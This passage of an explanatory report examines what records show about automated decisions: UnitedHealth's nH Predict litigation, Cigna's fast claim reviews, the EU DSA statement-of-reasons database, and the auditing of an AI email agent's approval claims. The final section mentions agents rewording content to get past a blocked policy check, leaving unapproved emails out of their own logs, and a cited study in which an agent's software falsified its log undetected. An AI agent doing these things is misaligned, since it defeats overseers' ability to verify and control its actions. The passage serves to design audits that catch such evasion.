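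In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed the claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts to proceed. Those contracts stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case is now about who made them. That question shaped Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's March 2026 ruling on what the company must hand over (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

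| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its design was meant to supplant doctors' decisions; its developers' names | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Handling of claims | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | The same for two other kinds of facility, where naviHealth does not use the tool |
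| Staff | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017; contact details of those who decided 300 patients' cases | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict and its members' names; documents on government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms |
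| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on projected savings | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |

CK's expert wanted a formula to check a calculation. The Minnesota plaintiffs need to know whether people followed the tool, and they may learn more about that from staff evaluations than from source code. For instance, if managers gave coordinators lower ratings when patients stayed longer than predicted, the coordinators had a reason to treat the prediction as a limit.

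Without the code and data, the plaintiffs cannot rerun the tool, so they need the predictions it made at the time. They could then compare each predicted discharge date with the day coverage ended. A close match alone would not show that doctors followed the tool, because accurate predictions would also match the decisions of doctors who ignored them. Better evidence would come from patients who recovered more slowly than predicted but still lost coverage on the predicted date.

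UnitedHealth had offered the names of the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' cases. Elkins found this insufficient because the lawsuit also concerns everyone in the proposed class. The company said that thousands of employees had been involved, so she settled on 300 patients. She also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase alone doesn't show whether the tool or the new management was responsible, because naviHealth took over this work for UnitedHealth's plans in the same month that the tool came into use.

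By February 2026 the company had produced more than 5,500 documents. In May, with the plaintiffs' agreement, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) gave it until the 6th to supply the staff names and the documents on investigations, and until the 20th to supply some personnel records.

### What a name and a timestamp establish

If a denial carries a doctor's name and the time 10:02:16, and the login system is secure, the sign-off is good evidence that someone using her account approved the denial at that moment. It also identifies someone to question. It doesn't show how long the review took unless the record also shows when the file was opened, as the benefit agency's log does.

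The record must also show what she had in front of her. Cigna says that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Former employees say that the doctors saw no patient records. Both accounts could be true, in which case the dispute is about whether looking at codes counts as a medical review. A saved copy of the screen would show what the system displayed to her, and an access log for the medical records would show whether she opened them. In van Terheyden's case, the bone pain that prompted the test might have been in his chart but not in the codes.

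She also needs the power to refuse. An article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq separates the control that a policy states, the mechanism that makes it work and the evidence that it worked in a particular case. It gives the example of a reviewer who can technically reject an output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day. The approval record would look the same if she had all week. To tell these situations apart, someone needs to know her targets and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the software. At Cigna, according to ProPublica, medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. (The same questions arise when a person approves an AI agent's actions.)

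### A pattern across 9,000 files

A reviewer who has thousands of files can look for patterns that no single file contains. In this invented example, an insurer's software recommends denying 9,000 claims in three months. The insurer assigns the claims at random to three doctors, who must read the medical record for each claim and can *override* the software by paying the claim.

| Invented figures | Dr A | Dr B | Dr C |
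|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Median time from opening to signing | 4 min | 3 min 30 s | 5 s |
| Claims signed within 10 seconds | 90 | 120 | 2,940 |
| Overrides | 330 (11%) | 270 (9%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Dr C opened one claim at 10:02:11 and signed the denial at 10:02:16. That proves little, because she may have read the medical record an hour earlier, or the claim may have had an obvious defect. Dr A signed 90 of her own claims just as fast. But those explanations would have to hold for nearly all of Dr C's 3,000 claims, and they don't account for her overrides.

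Doctors A and B overrode the software in 10% of their cases. At that rate, Dr C would have overridden it about 300 times. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves such a number, is

√(3,000 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 16

She overrode it three times, about 18 standard deviations below the expected number. Because the claims were assigned at random, we can't explain this by saying she got the easy cases. She either applied a far stricter standard than her colleagues or barely reviewed the claims, and the five seconds point to the second explanation.

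The figures don't prove that Dr C ignored the file of any one patient whose claim she denied, since she spent more than ten seconds on 60 files and his may be one of them. They also don't prove that the denial was wrong. If her colleagues' standard is correct, about 300 of her claims deserved payment and she paid three, so roughly 297 of her 2,997 denials, or one in ten, were wrong. The other nine in ten would have been denied after a careful reading too. The table doesn't show which group this patient belongs to, so a doctor has to read his medical record to find out.

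The same figures could support a claim that the insurer broke a promise to have doctors review each case. Drozd made a similar distinction in the Cigna ruling, allowing the claims about how Cigna made its decisions to proceed but not the claims for the money.

Appeals are a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% of Dr C's patients appealed and 90% of those won, there would be about 135 reversals, which is 4.5% of her denials. Nobody would have tested the other 2,847 denials, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If the 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict comes from appeals, it has the same limitation.

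### What state laws ask for

The Cigna plaintiffs rely on a California statute that requires a licensed physician competent in the clinical issues to make any denial based on medical necessity. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, added rules on AI to that statute. Software may not itself make these denials, and the clinician who decides must consider the patient's history, individual circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. The insurer must also let state regulators inspect the software. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in the summer of 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

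These laws are specific about who must decide but much less specific about proof. Neither requires a minimum reading time or a record of which documents the doctor opened. An insurer could therefore answer a regulator's first inquiry with a name and a timestamp, and the regulator would have to ask for more.

Regulators seem to care about more than the signature. Maryland law requires medical directors to be objective and flexible, and the state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, found it hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds met his state's requirement of a thorough, fair and objective investigation.

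### How people respond to being recorded

A legislature could require insurers to log every file a doctor opens and for how long. Once doctors knew about the log, some might leave a patient's chart open without reading it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) studied how keeping records for accountability changes the work being recorded.

The researchers recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform that pays participants, and gave them a short screening survey. They invited people who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems to take the full survey, and stopped at 100 responses. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience in their role. They answered multiple-choice questions and could add comments.

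Most respondents (87%) said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. The purpose was usually internal, with 74% citing monitoring or improving the system's performance and only 31% citing legal and regulatory compliance. Almost half (47%) said that their organisation also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive. In their comments, seven mentioned better compliance, five employee wellbeing and four efficiency. When asked about employees, 22% said people had changed their behaviour, and one said colleagues had become "more careful" in recording orders and customer details.

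But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some described colleagues who became depressed or less active at work, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". Another response to this survey, the source of the earlier example of bulk changes before an audit, said that people made those changes to fit their performance targets. Chappidi and colleagues also raise the possibility that people adjust the timing of entries, categorise events favourably or falsify records, but give no figure for how often this happens.

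The percentages are rough. Even in a random sample of 100 people, a result of 23% could reflect a true figure of about 15% to 32%, and people who take paid surveys online are not a random sample of those who run algorithmic systems. Nobody checked the answers against the organisations' records. Respondents may not know about colleagues who hide changes well, and may not want to report their own. Many had probably joined after the record-keeping began, so they would struggle to compare practices before and after. The survey also wasn't about doctors reviewing insurance claims, so it doesn't show how many of them would leave a chart open just so that a timer records enough time.

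A reviewer has some reason to prefer figures that an institution collected before anyone expected an outsider to see them. Cigna's scorecards fit that description, although a doctor whose employer tracked her speed may have had a reason to look fast.

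## Content removals in the EU's public database: what a statement of reasons answers

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires an online platform to tell users why it removed a post, hid a product listing or suspended an account. Article 24(5) requires the platform to send a copy of each explanation to a public database. Outsiders can therefore read billions of explanations of individual decisions, which they cannot do for credit scores or insurance denials.

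Article 17 applies when a hosting service restricts content because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its own terms. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the service owes the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". As Brandes summarises the article, the statement must contain:

- the restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration
- the facts and circumstances that the service relied on
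- whether it used automated means
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can seek redress

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' content to the public, have to file copies of their statements of reasons in the database. They must remove any personal data first.

The European Commission reported 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days on the database's home page in early September 2026. They came from 367 active platforms, which had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. By 16 November, the search page listed 4,703,188,975 statements. The search function drops statements after 180 days, so this is presumably also a six-month figure, about 26 million a day, rather than the total since the database opened in 2023.

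The daily download files stay online for 18 months, then the Commission moves them to internal storage. A user who sues two years after a removal will no longer find the entry on the site.

### How platforms differ

Before the database, platforms published only totals, usually covering six months or more, so researchers could see how much a platform removed but not how it treated individual posts. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) called the database revolutionary for this reason.

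Platforms still publish the totals, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) uses this format to compare all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own reports for those months. The two counts should in principle match. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms.

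| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) | Researchers' score for the database entries (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 4.29 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 4.29 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 4.29 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 3.43 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 4.00 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 3.57 |
| X | none | 20.87 | 1.00 |
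| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 | 4.00 |

If the reports are right, the database lacks nearly all the decisions of this kind by LinkedIn, Snapchat, X and YouTube. A reader could not discover that from any single statement. But the platforms may count actions differently in their reports and in the database. Each platform wrote both its report and its database statements, so neither is an independent check on the other, even if they match perfectly.

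X is the oddest case. Almost all of the statements it did file, about 218,000, concern synthetic media, although X is a micro-blogging platform. In practically all of them, X reports making the decision without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. X's own report was much more detailed and consistent than these statements, and the researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two. The scores are the researchers' own judgments, and some look generous. LinkedIn, for example, shares the top score, although its report lists about 27 times as many actions as it entered in the database.

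The DSA requires platforms to file statements of reasons "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat filed almost immediately, but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their statements as fully automated. The Commission's figure of 43% therefore depends on how each platform uses the label.

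Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, studied 439 million statements that the same eight platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They found that platforms applied 99% of decisions uniformly across the EU and the wider European Economic Area. That finding depends only on platforms filling in the territory correctly. They also found that automated moderation was associated with faster enforcement, but this result depends on the dates of the content and the decision, and at least one platform has admitted to filing a made-up date.

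### Ten questions about one removal

These studies analyze the database's statements in bulk. Someone who disputes a single removal needs to know whether its statement contains enough information to do so. One way to check is to use the ten questions in Brandes's single-author preprint of November 2026. He derives them from the four uses an adequate record must serve: explaining the decision, bounding it, re-deriving it and challenging it.

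He tests each of the ten questions by leaving its answer out of a record that answers the other nine. He keeps the question if the missing answer makes at least one of the four uses impossible for the reader.

Suppose an online marketplace bans fixed-blade knives longer than 12 cm, except kitchen knives. A seller lists an 18 cm filleting knife in the "Fishing" category, and the marketplace removes the listing. The following answers would satisfy Brandes.

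| Question | Answer for the knife | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who was it? | The marketplace, through its scanning software, flagged the listing as a banned knife | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 2. Why was this not already settled? | A filleting knife could be fishing gear or a kitchen knife, and the rule does not specify which | Explain, bound |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | Two photos, the title, the stated blade length of 18 cm and the "Fishing" category | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
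| 4. Who or what decided? | A moderator on the product-safety team | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Rule 4.2, on blades over 12 cm. The moderator treated the knife as fishing gear because of its category | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | Listing removed throughout the EU from 2 November, with no end date | All four |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | That the knife is illegal, or that the seller was dishonest | Bound |
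| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Rule 4.2 keeps its wording, and the seller keeps the knife under "Fishing" | Bound, challenge |
| 9. Can a reader re-derive the decision? | The comparison of lengths, yes. Choosing between fishing gear and kitchen knife took judgment | Re-derive |
| 10. Where can the seller challenge it, and on what grounds? | The marketplace's appeal form, if the knife is for kitchen use or the length is wrong | Challenge |

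If the marketplace leaves out the answer to question 7, a payment company that sees a removal under a weapons rule might close the seller's account, because the record doesn't show that the knife may be legal. Without the answer to question 8, the seller may not realise that moving the listing to "Kitchenware" could solve her problem. Without the answer to question 9, a reviewer could compare 18 cm with 12 cm and conclude that the measurements decided the case, when the decision depended on what counts as a kitchen knife.

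Leaving out the material (question 3) is more serious, because a reader then can't explain what persuaded the moderator, repeat the comparison of lengths, or object that the seller had mistyped the length.

The argument for each question is convincing if one accepts the four uses. Brandes admits that it doesn't show the ten questions are enough together, and he wrote them with his own record format in mind. He didn't test the questions with readers, so nobody knows whether people given all ten answers explain or challenge decisions better than people given an ordinary notice.

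Question 2 also limits where the approach applies, because Brandes thinks that if nothing was unsettled, there was no decision to record and an ordinary log will do. When a platform deletes the ten-thousandth copy of a known spam message, asking why the matter was unsettled seems pointless. But in one of his examples, software applies a fixed rule, and he still counts the matter as unsettled, partly because people may dispute the choice of rule. On that reading, almost any removal would count as unsettled.

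### What the database has room for

Brandes then applied the questions to the database's format, which he had not designed. He assigned each of its 35 attributes to the question it helps to answer. A question counts as answered in full if the format has a dedicated field for the answer. It counts as answered in part if a reader has to infer the answer from fields with another purpose, or if the dedicated field can hold only some of it.

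The format answers four questions in full. It has fields for the facts relied on (question 3), the rule and why the content falls under it (question 5), and the restriction with its territory and dates (question 6). For question 4, every published entry names the platform and shows whether the decision was automated.

A statement of reasons partly answers two of the questions. A reader can identify the type of content and the source of any complaint, but the format does not separate the original assertion from the ground for the decision (question 1). When a platform acts under its own terms, it can use an optional yes-or-no field to indicate that it does not consider the content illegal, but the format has no other field for stating what a restriction does not establish (question 7).

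The database has no field for the remaining four questions: why the matter was unsettled (2), what the restriction depends on (8), whether anyone can re-derive it (9) and how to challenge it (10).

Whether an answer counts as full or partial is a matter of judgment. Brandes raised three of the ten grades during the work, one of them after the coding of real statements. He raised two because he had been stricter with the database than with his own format, and the third because he had overlooked the yes-or-no field on illegality. But a reader can easily confirm from the list of attributes that the database has no field for any of the last four questions.

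A full grade means that the format has room for an answer, not that anyone has given one. The European Commission's *API and Schema* page allows up to 5,000 characters for the facts and 2,000 for the explanation of why content breaks the platform's terms, and it specifies no minimum for either. The marketplace could file the knife removal like this:

- Facts relied on: "Item reviewed and found in breach of our rules."
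- Contractual ground: "Prohibited items policy."
- Explanation: "This item is prohibited."

Nothing in the published rules would cause the database to reject an uninformative entry if the platform filled in the required dates, territory, category and automation labels. The database does reject an entry that lacks a required field, or one that says "maybe" where a fixed term for the level of automation is expected. Platforms can submit up to 100 statements together, and one such error stops the whole batch. The rules therefore give platforms a strong reason to fill in every required field, but not to write anything useful.

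### What 25 platforms wrote

To see what platforms write, Brandes shuffled the 396 platforms listed in the database's filter. He went down the list and took each platform's first listed statement for 2 November 2026, skipping platforms that had none, until he had 25 statements. Two of the 25 came from later in November because the database returned errors. A language model graded the statements on all ten questions, another model reviewed the grades, and Brandes checked the final grades. No independent person has repeated the grading.

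It was hard to decide when a text is specific. Under the written rule, a text earns full marks on questions 1, 3 and 5 if it names the feature or behaviour of the item that the decision rests on, even if it only repeats the condition of a narrow rule, as in "Blade longer than permitted". After 13 statements had been read, but before any grading, the coding shifted to a stricter reading that accepts only a fact about the particular item, such as "the listing gives a blade length of 18 cm". Brandes treats the written rule as primary because it came first, and reports both.

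| Question | Database format | 25 statements, written rule (full / partial / none) | Full answers, stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | Partial | 7 / 18 / 0 | 1 |
| 2. Why unsettled | None | 0 / 1 / 24 | 0 |
| 3. Material | Full | 7 / 18 / 0 | 1 |
| 4. Who decided | Full | 25 / 0 / 0 | 25 |
| 5. Rule and application | Full | 7 / 18 / 0 | 1 |
| 6. Resulting status | Full | 25 / 0 / 0 | 25 |
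| 7. What it does not establish | Partial | 0 / 5 / 20 | 0 |
| 8. What it depends on | None | 1 / 0 / 24 | 0 |
| 9. Re-derivation | None | 0 / 0 / 25 | 0 |
| 10. Route of challenge | None | 0 / 0 / 25 | 0 |

Question 5 asks why the content falls under the rule. No text explained this in 18 of the 25 statements, or in 24 under the stricter reading. Most of the 18 restated the ground or the category, described the process, or named no rule. The format has a field for this explanation, and Brandes had expected most statements to answer the question in full.

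The six statements that pass only under the written rule include one rejecting a photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue" and one restricting an item "because it contains pre-owned products". A seller would know roughly what to fix from these. The only statement that passes under both readings names two permissions that a browser extension requested but did not use. The developer can check that claim and either correct the extension or show that the platform was wrong.

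Free text did little to make up for the missing fields. One platform did indicate uncertainty by writing that it "suspected" a user of posting prohibited content. Another told a host that updating a registration would allow short-term stays again, which showed that the restriction depended on the registration. No statement in the sample mentioned a way to challenge the decision.

The 25 statements Brandes drew cannot represent all 4.7 billion. Brandes drew one per platform, so a national marketplace counts as much as Pinterest. Almost all the statements also come from a single day. The sample does show that statements without a usable reason get into the database, and that they come from more than one or two careless platforms.

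In the database's required field for the facts relied on, one platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty". A check for blank fields accepts this because the field contains text. The word may be a template placeholder that no one replaced, but the entry doesn't show how it got there.

Another platform explained in the free text of its statement that the team making the decision did not know when the content had appeared. To upload the form, the platform had copied the date of the decision into the required field for the content's date. A researcher who analyses only the dates would count the case as a same-day removal. Copied dates could also produce the same-day pattern in X's entries, although there is no evidence that X copied them.

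### What software can and cannot catch

Both entries came through a system that checks whether required fields contain allowed values. *Schema validation* compares a record with a machine-readable list of the fields it must have and the kinds of value each may hold. If the list requires a text but sets no minimum length, an empty text is valid. Brandes's own format has the same weakness.

Brandes used this to build the almost empty record mentioned at the start. He replaced every value with the emptiest one the schema allows, which left 25 of the 36 text values blank. The rest were identifiers, dates and terms from fixed lists. The record contained no claim, rule, reason or route for challenging the decision. It indicated that the decision could be re-derived, but not how.

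Brandes wrote three more checks. The first looks for fields that the subject area requires, the second for empty answers, and the third for contradictions, such as evidence dated after the decision. The first two each reject the almost empty record. But all four checks accept stock phrases, as he discovered from the five example records he had distributed with his format. Those records came from a template, and their sections on how to challenge a decision had identical wording in all five subject areas, so a dispute over a dataset label had the same route of appeal as a decision to admit a piece of software.

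Software can find such *template answers* only by comparing many records. The full versions of the database's daily files include the free text, so a researcher could count how often a platform uses exactly the same explanation. A high count would not prove that the platform had been careless, because a marketplace that removes the same counterfeit watch 10,000 times can truthfully give the same reason each time.

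The 164 defective records described at the start are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Validation caught only the 51 (31%) that lacked a required property. Brandes had designed the other 113 to be valid under the schema and had written a further check to catch each kind of defect. If he had emptied 200 answers instead of 60, the same validation software would have caught 17% of the defective records.

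Two other invented records reveal more about the limits of checking. In one, three people had to decide whether to label a dataset item "medical device". They split two to one, and a model's suggestion agreed with the minority. Brandes rewrote the record to describe the decision as unanimous and deleted the remaining doubt. The false version passes all four checks and also reads like a good record. A reviewer would need outside evidence to expose it, such as the labelling platform's own log.

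The other record accurately documents a wrong decision about a clinical trial whose registered main outcome had changed. Under the rule, software should mark such a change as "material", meaning that it needs review, if it came after the trial began enrolling patients. This change came before the trial started, but the software marked it as material anyway. The record lists the dates and describes how the software read the start date without comparing it with the date of the change.

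This record also passes all four checks. But a reader who applies the rule to the dates gets a different answer, and the record contains the address for objections. A programmer could write a check for this rule, just as the marketplace could have software compare blade lengths with 12 cm. A general check cannot do this because it doesn't interpret rules.

### The entry and the notice

The Commission has a reasonable explanation for some of what is missing. It says in its FAQ that the database leaves out redress options because they are relevant only to the person who receives the statement. Article 17 requires the marketplace to include them in the notice it sends the seller. Brandes accepts this explanation and does not consider the omission a defect.

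Removing personal data also makes some entries less informative. A full account of why a platform suspended somebody for harassment might identify both the harasser and the victim, so a vaguer public version is sometimes the right one. The database also leaves out the removed content. A reader of the knife entry could not see the photos, however well the marketplace had described them, so they could rarely judge whether the decision was right. The FAQ refers researchers who need the content to a separate procedure under Article 40.

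The Commission built the database for scrutiny of platforms and for monitoring illegal and harmful content. Nobody can read 26 million statements a day, so fixed categories that a computer can count suit these purposes better than detailed written explanations. Trujillo and colleagues, for example, found the apparent gaps in YouTube's and LinkedIn's entries by counting. But Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, judged that the database falls short of its objectives of transparency, scrutiny and monitoring illegal content.

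A statement of reasons also does not show whether the decision was later reversed, because none of its 35 attributes records a reversal. If the marketplace restores the knife listing next week, a reader of the original entry will not learn of it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*, platforms reversed about 50 million decisions in the law's first two years, and 30% of 165 million internal appeals succeeded.

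The defence that users get a fuller notice depends on what platforms send them. Brandes did not examine any notices, which could be far more specific than the public entries or just as formulaic. In a complaint about YouTube under the DSA, GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, alleges that users often cannot tell why the platform suspended an account or found that a post broke its rules. The database is not enough to verify this allegation. But every entry has an identifier that is unique within its platform, so a regulator could pick a few hundred entries and ask the platform for the notice and internal file behind each.

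## "A person approves every external email": which records can settle the claim

A regulator who asks a platform for the file behind one removal is checking one decision. A reviewer needs different evidence to check a company's claim about everything a system does. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, to email documents to people outside the firm. The firm tells its customers that a person approves every external email.

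Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work out which records could prove or disprove the claim that a person approves every external email. They invented the firm, its emails and its logs, and did not run an agent, so the case can show what follows from a given set of records but not how often real firms have them.

### Rewriting the claim

The public version of the claim is too vague to check. It leaves open whether a click in the agent's chat window counts as approval and whether one approval can cover forty emails. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if someone has fixed its policy, scope, records and decision rule before the check begins, and the reviewer can obtain the records. They adapted this from assurance engagements, in which an auditor and a client agree on the criteria before the auditor examines anything.

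| What the claim must name | In the email case | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and its version | P-7: before sending, the agent needs a grant that the user has approved and that names the recipient and the attachment's hash | The firm loosens the rule in April and judges March by the new one |
| The actions and the period | The agent's external emails with attachments in March | The firm leaves out a bad week |
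| The records and who writes them | The agent's own log; the authorization server's log and the mail gateway's log, which other teams run | A reviewer mistakes three copies of the agent's account for three witnesses |
| The decision rule | Supported if the records show a valid grant for every such email, contradicted if they show one email without a grant, otherwise undecidable | After an exception turns up, the firm argues that a click was enough |

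An *authorization server* is a separate system that prompts a signed-in user for permission and records the answer. The permission it issues is the *grant*. A *mail gateway* is the server that the firm's outgoing mail passes through. The hash lets both systems identify the exact file without keeping a copy.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the public one. If the agent pasted a confidential paragraph into an email and attached nothing, the check would not cover that email. A customer who read "every external email" would probably expect it to be covered, so a reviewer who gives a verdict on the rewritten claim should point out the difference.

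### Five sets of evidence

The reviewer in this case gets five different sets of evidence, which Zhao and colleagues label states A to E.

In state A, she has only the agent's configuration: the list of tools it can use and the setting that makes it ask for approval. She cannot settle the March claim from this, because a configuration does not record the emails themselves, and somebody could have switched the setting off for an afternoon.

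State B concerns a single email, tx-19. All three logs show the same recipient and attachment hash, and the server recorded the user's approval, so this email meets P-7. The claim about March remains undecidable, since the agent may have sent other emails without approval.

For tx-23, in state C, the agent's interface logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email. But the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for it. The email therefore violates P-7, and this one violation contradicts the claim about March. The user may still have clicked "send" deliberately, and the evidence does not show who was responsible for the missing grant.

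In State D, the agent's log entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the correlation identifier, a shared reference number that would link the email to an approval. The server's log might have supplied the missing information, but the firm lost that hour of the log when it moved its storage. The email is therefore undecidable. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because a person may have approved the email and the only evidence may have been in the lost hour.

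In state E, the hash chain and signature on the agent's log both verify, and the log lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway's log lists four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. P-7 applies only to the agent's emails, so a reviewer can't decide whether the fourth complied until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, shows who sent it.

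None of the five states supports the March claim. Even without tx-23, the reviewer would have to match every March delivery in the gateway's log to a grant before she could call the claim supported.

State D also gives a firm that expects a bad result an incentive to lose the server's log, because the verdict then changes from contradicted to undecidable. Zhao and colleagues want auditors to report a lost log as a separate failing and to name the record that would have settled the question. They leave open who should bear the uncertainty and whether missing evidence should ever count as a violation. The burden should probably fall on a firm that has chosen to advertise the claim. A reviewer can't call the claim false on the evidence of state D, but the firm no longer has good grounds for making it.

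### A click in the agent's window and a grant on a separate server

A person apparently did click in tx-23, but the log can't prove it because the agent's own software wrote the entry. The log would look the same if a bug had written "confirmed" before the user answered, or if the agent's team had added the entry afterwards.

*AI-Auth* (2026), a draft technical standard for how AI agents prove their identity and get permission to act, takes the same position. Under the draft, a confirmation in the agent's interface does not authorize an action by itself, and the agent must link it to a grant from the authorization server. For instance, the agent asks the server for permission, and the server sends a notification to an authenticator app on the user's phone. The user approves or refuses there, so the agent never handles her login details and the agent's team cannot write the server's record.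 According to the draft, the protocol for this exchange fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task, as an email agent often would.

The grant must also specify the recipient and the attachment. If it only permits the agent to "send email", a user could approve a brochure and the agent could attach the client list. P-7 prevents this by requiring the recipient and the attachment's hash. *AI-Auth* requires every audit entry to include the agent, the user, the action requested, the decision and the time, but does not expressly require the recipient or the file. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a standard could bind each approval to the exact details it covers and require audit entries to include them.

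A valid grant still doesn't show that the user opened the attachment or understood it. Zhao and colleagues think that trying to fix this by requiring separate approval for every email may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes. They prefer a grant for a defined batch, such as forty named invoices to forty named addresses, which a reviewer can check just as well.

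Events before the approval can matter too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same group, gives an example in which an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the new version. If the record contains only the final email and its approval, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the check.

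### Two histories that leave the same records

These verdicts rest on the following assumptions. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it didn't take. The gateway and the server are independent writers, which means that they accurately record what passes through them and that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. If the server records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

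Two different versions of March could produce the same agent log. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. A reviewer who has only that log must give the same verdict in both versions. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c* and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

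In symbols, let R(w) be the records that a history w leaves behind, and let V be the rule that turns records into a verdict. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Then

if R(w₁) = R(w₂), then V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂))

and if the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both. A cleverer reader doesn't help, because she is reading the same log.

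The standard is strict because a sound rule must never give a wrong answer. Many reviewers accept less certainty. A civil court, for example, may only need to find the claim more likely true than not, and it could give some weight to a tidy log from a team with no motive to hide anything. "Undecidable" here means that the records don't rule out either answer, though one may be much more likely.

Zhao and colleagues draw three consequences from the argument, the first of which they call coverage. If the agent could have sent an unapproved email without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". The gateway's log helps because *c* would appear in it. Financial auditors do something similar when they start from outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. The reviewer should check each delivery in the gateway's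 log against the agent's log, then check each email in the agent's log against the gateway's.

The two histories for authorization contain the same emails, but in one a person approved tx-19, while in the other nobody did and the agent's software generated a false confirmation. Unless an independent record shows that a person approved this recipient and this file, the reviewer has no reliable way to tell the two apart. A missing field is as serious a problem as a missing log. Nian and colleagues had already proved a version of this for single policies, showing that a policy is undecidable if none of the relevant entries contains a field the policy requires, however many events the system logged.

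A signed log therefore can't support the claim either. If the agent never logs *c*, the hash chain shows no break, as with the letter that the benefit agency never scanned. This is true even if the firm regularly deposits the latest hash with an outsider. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's software falsify its own log, and the hash chain still verified.

Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the gateway lists 240 emails from the agent in March. If the reviewer matches 239 of them to grants but cannot resolve the last one, the claim is undecidable. If she finds one email that the agent sent without a grant, the claim is false regardless of the other 239. The agent's log is useful here as an admission. The gateway shows that tx-23 left the firm, and the agent's entry shows that the agent sent it. That second fact is missing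 for the fourth email in state E.

One email sent without approval is enough to refute the claim, but the reviewer also needs a server log known to be complete. Otherwise, the email may have been approved and the server may have lost the record. Refuting the claim therefore takes less evidence than proving it, but the difference is smaller than it first appears.

A firm could avoid some of this difficulty by making a weaker claim, such as that a person approves at least 99% of external emails. Over a longer period with thousands of emails, a reviewer could then check a random sample of 300. If 1% or more of the emails lacked approval, the chance of finding none of those in the sample would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She would have to draw the sample from the gateway's list, because a sample from the agent's log can't include an email that the agent left out.

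### Categories and relations

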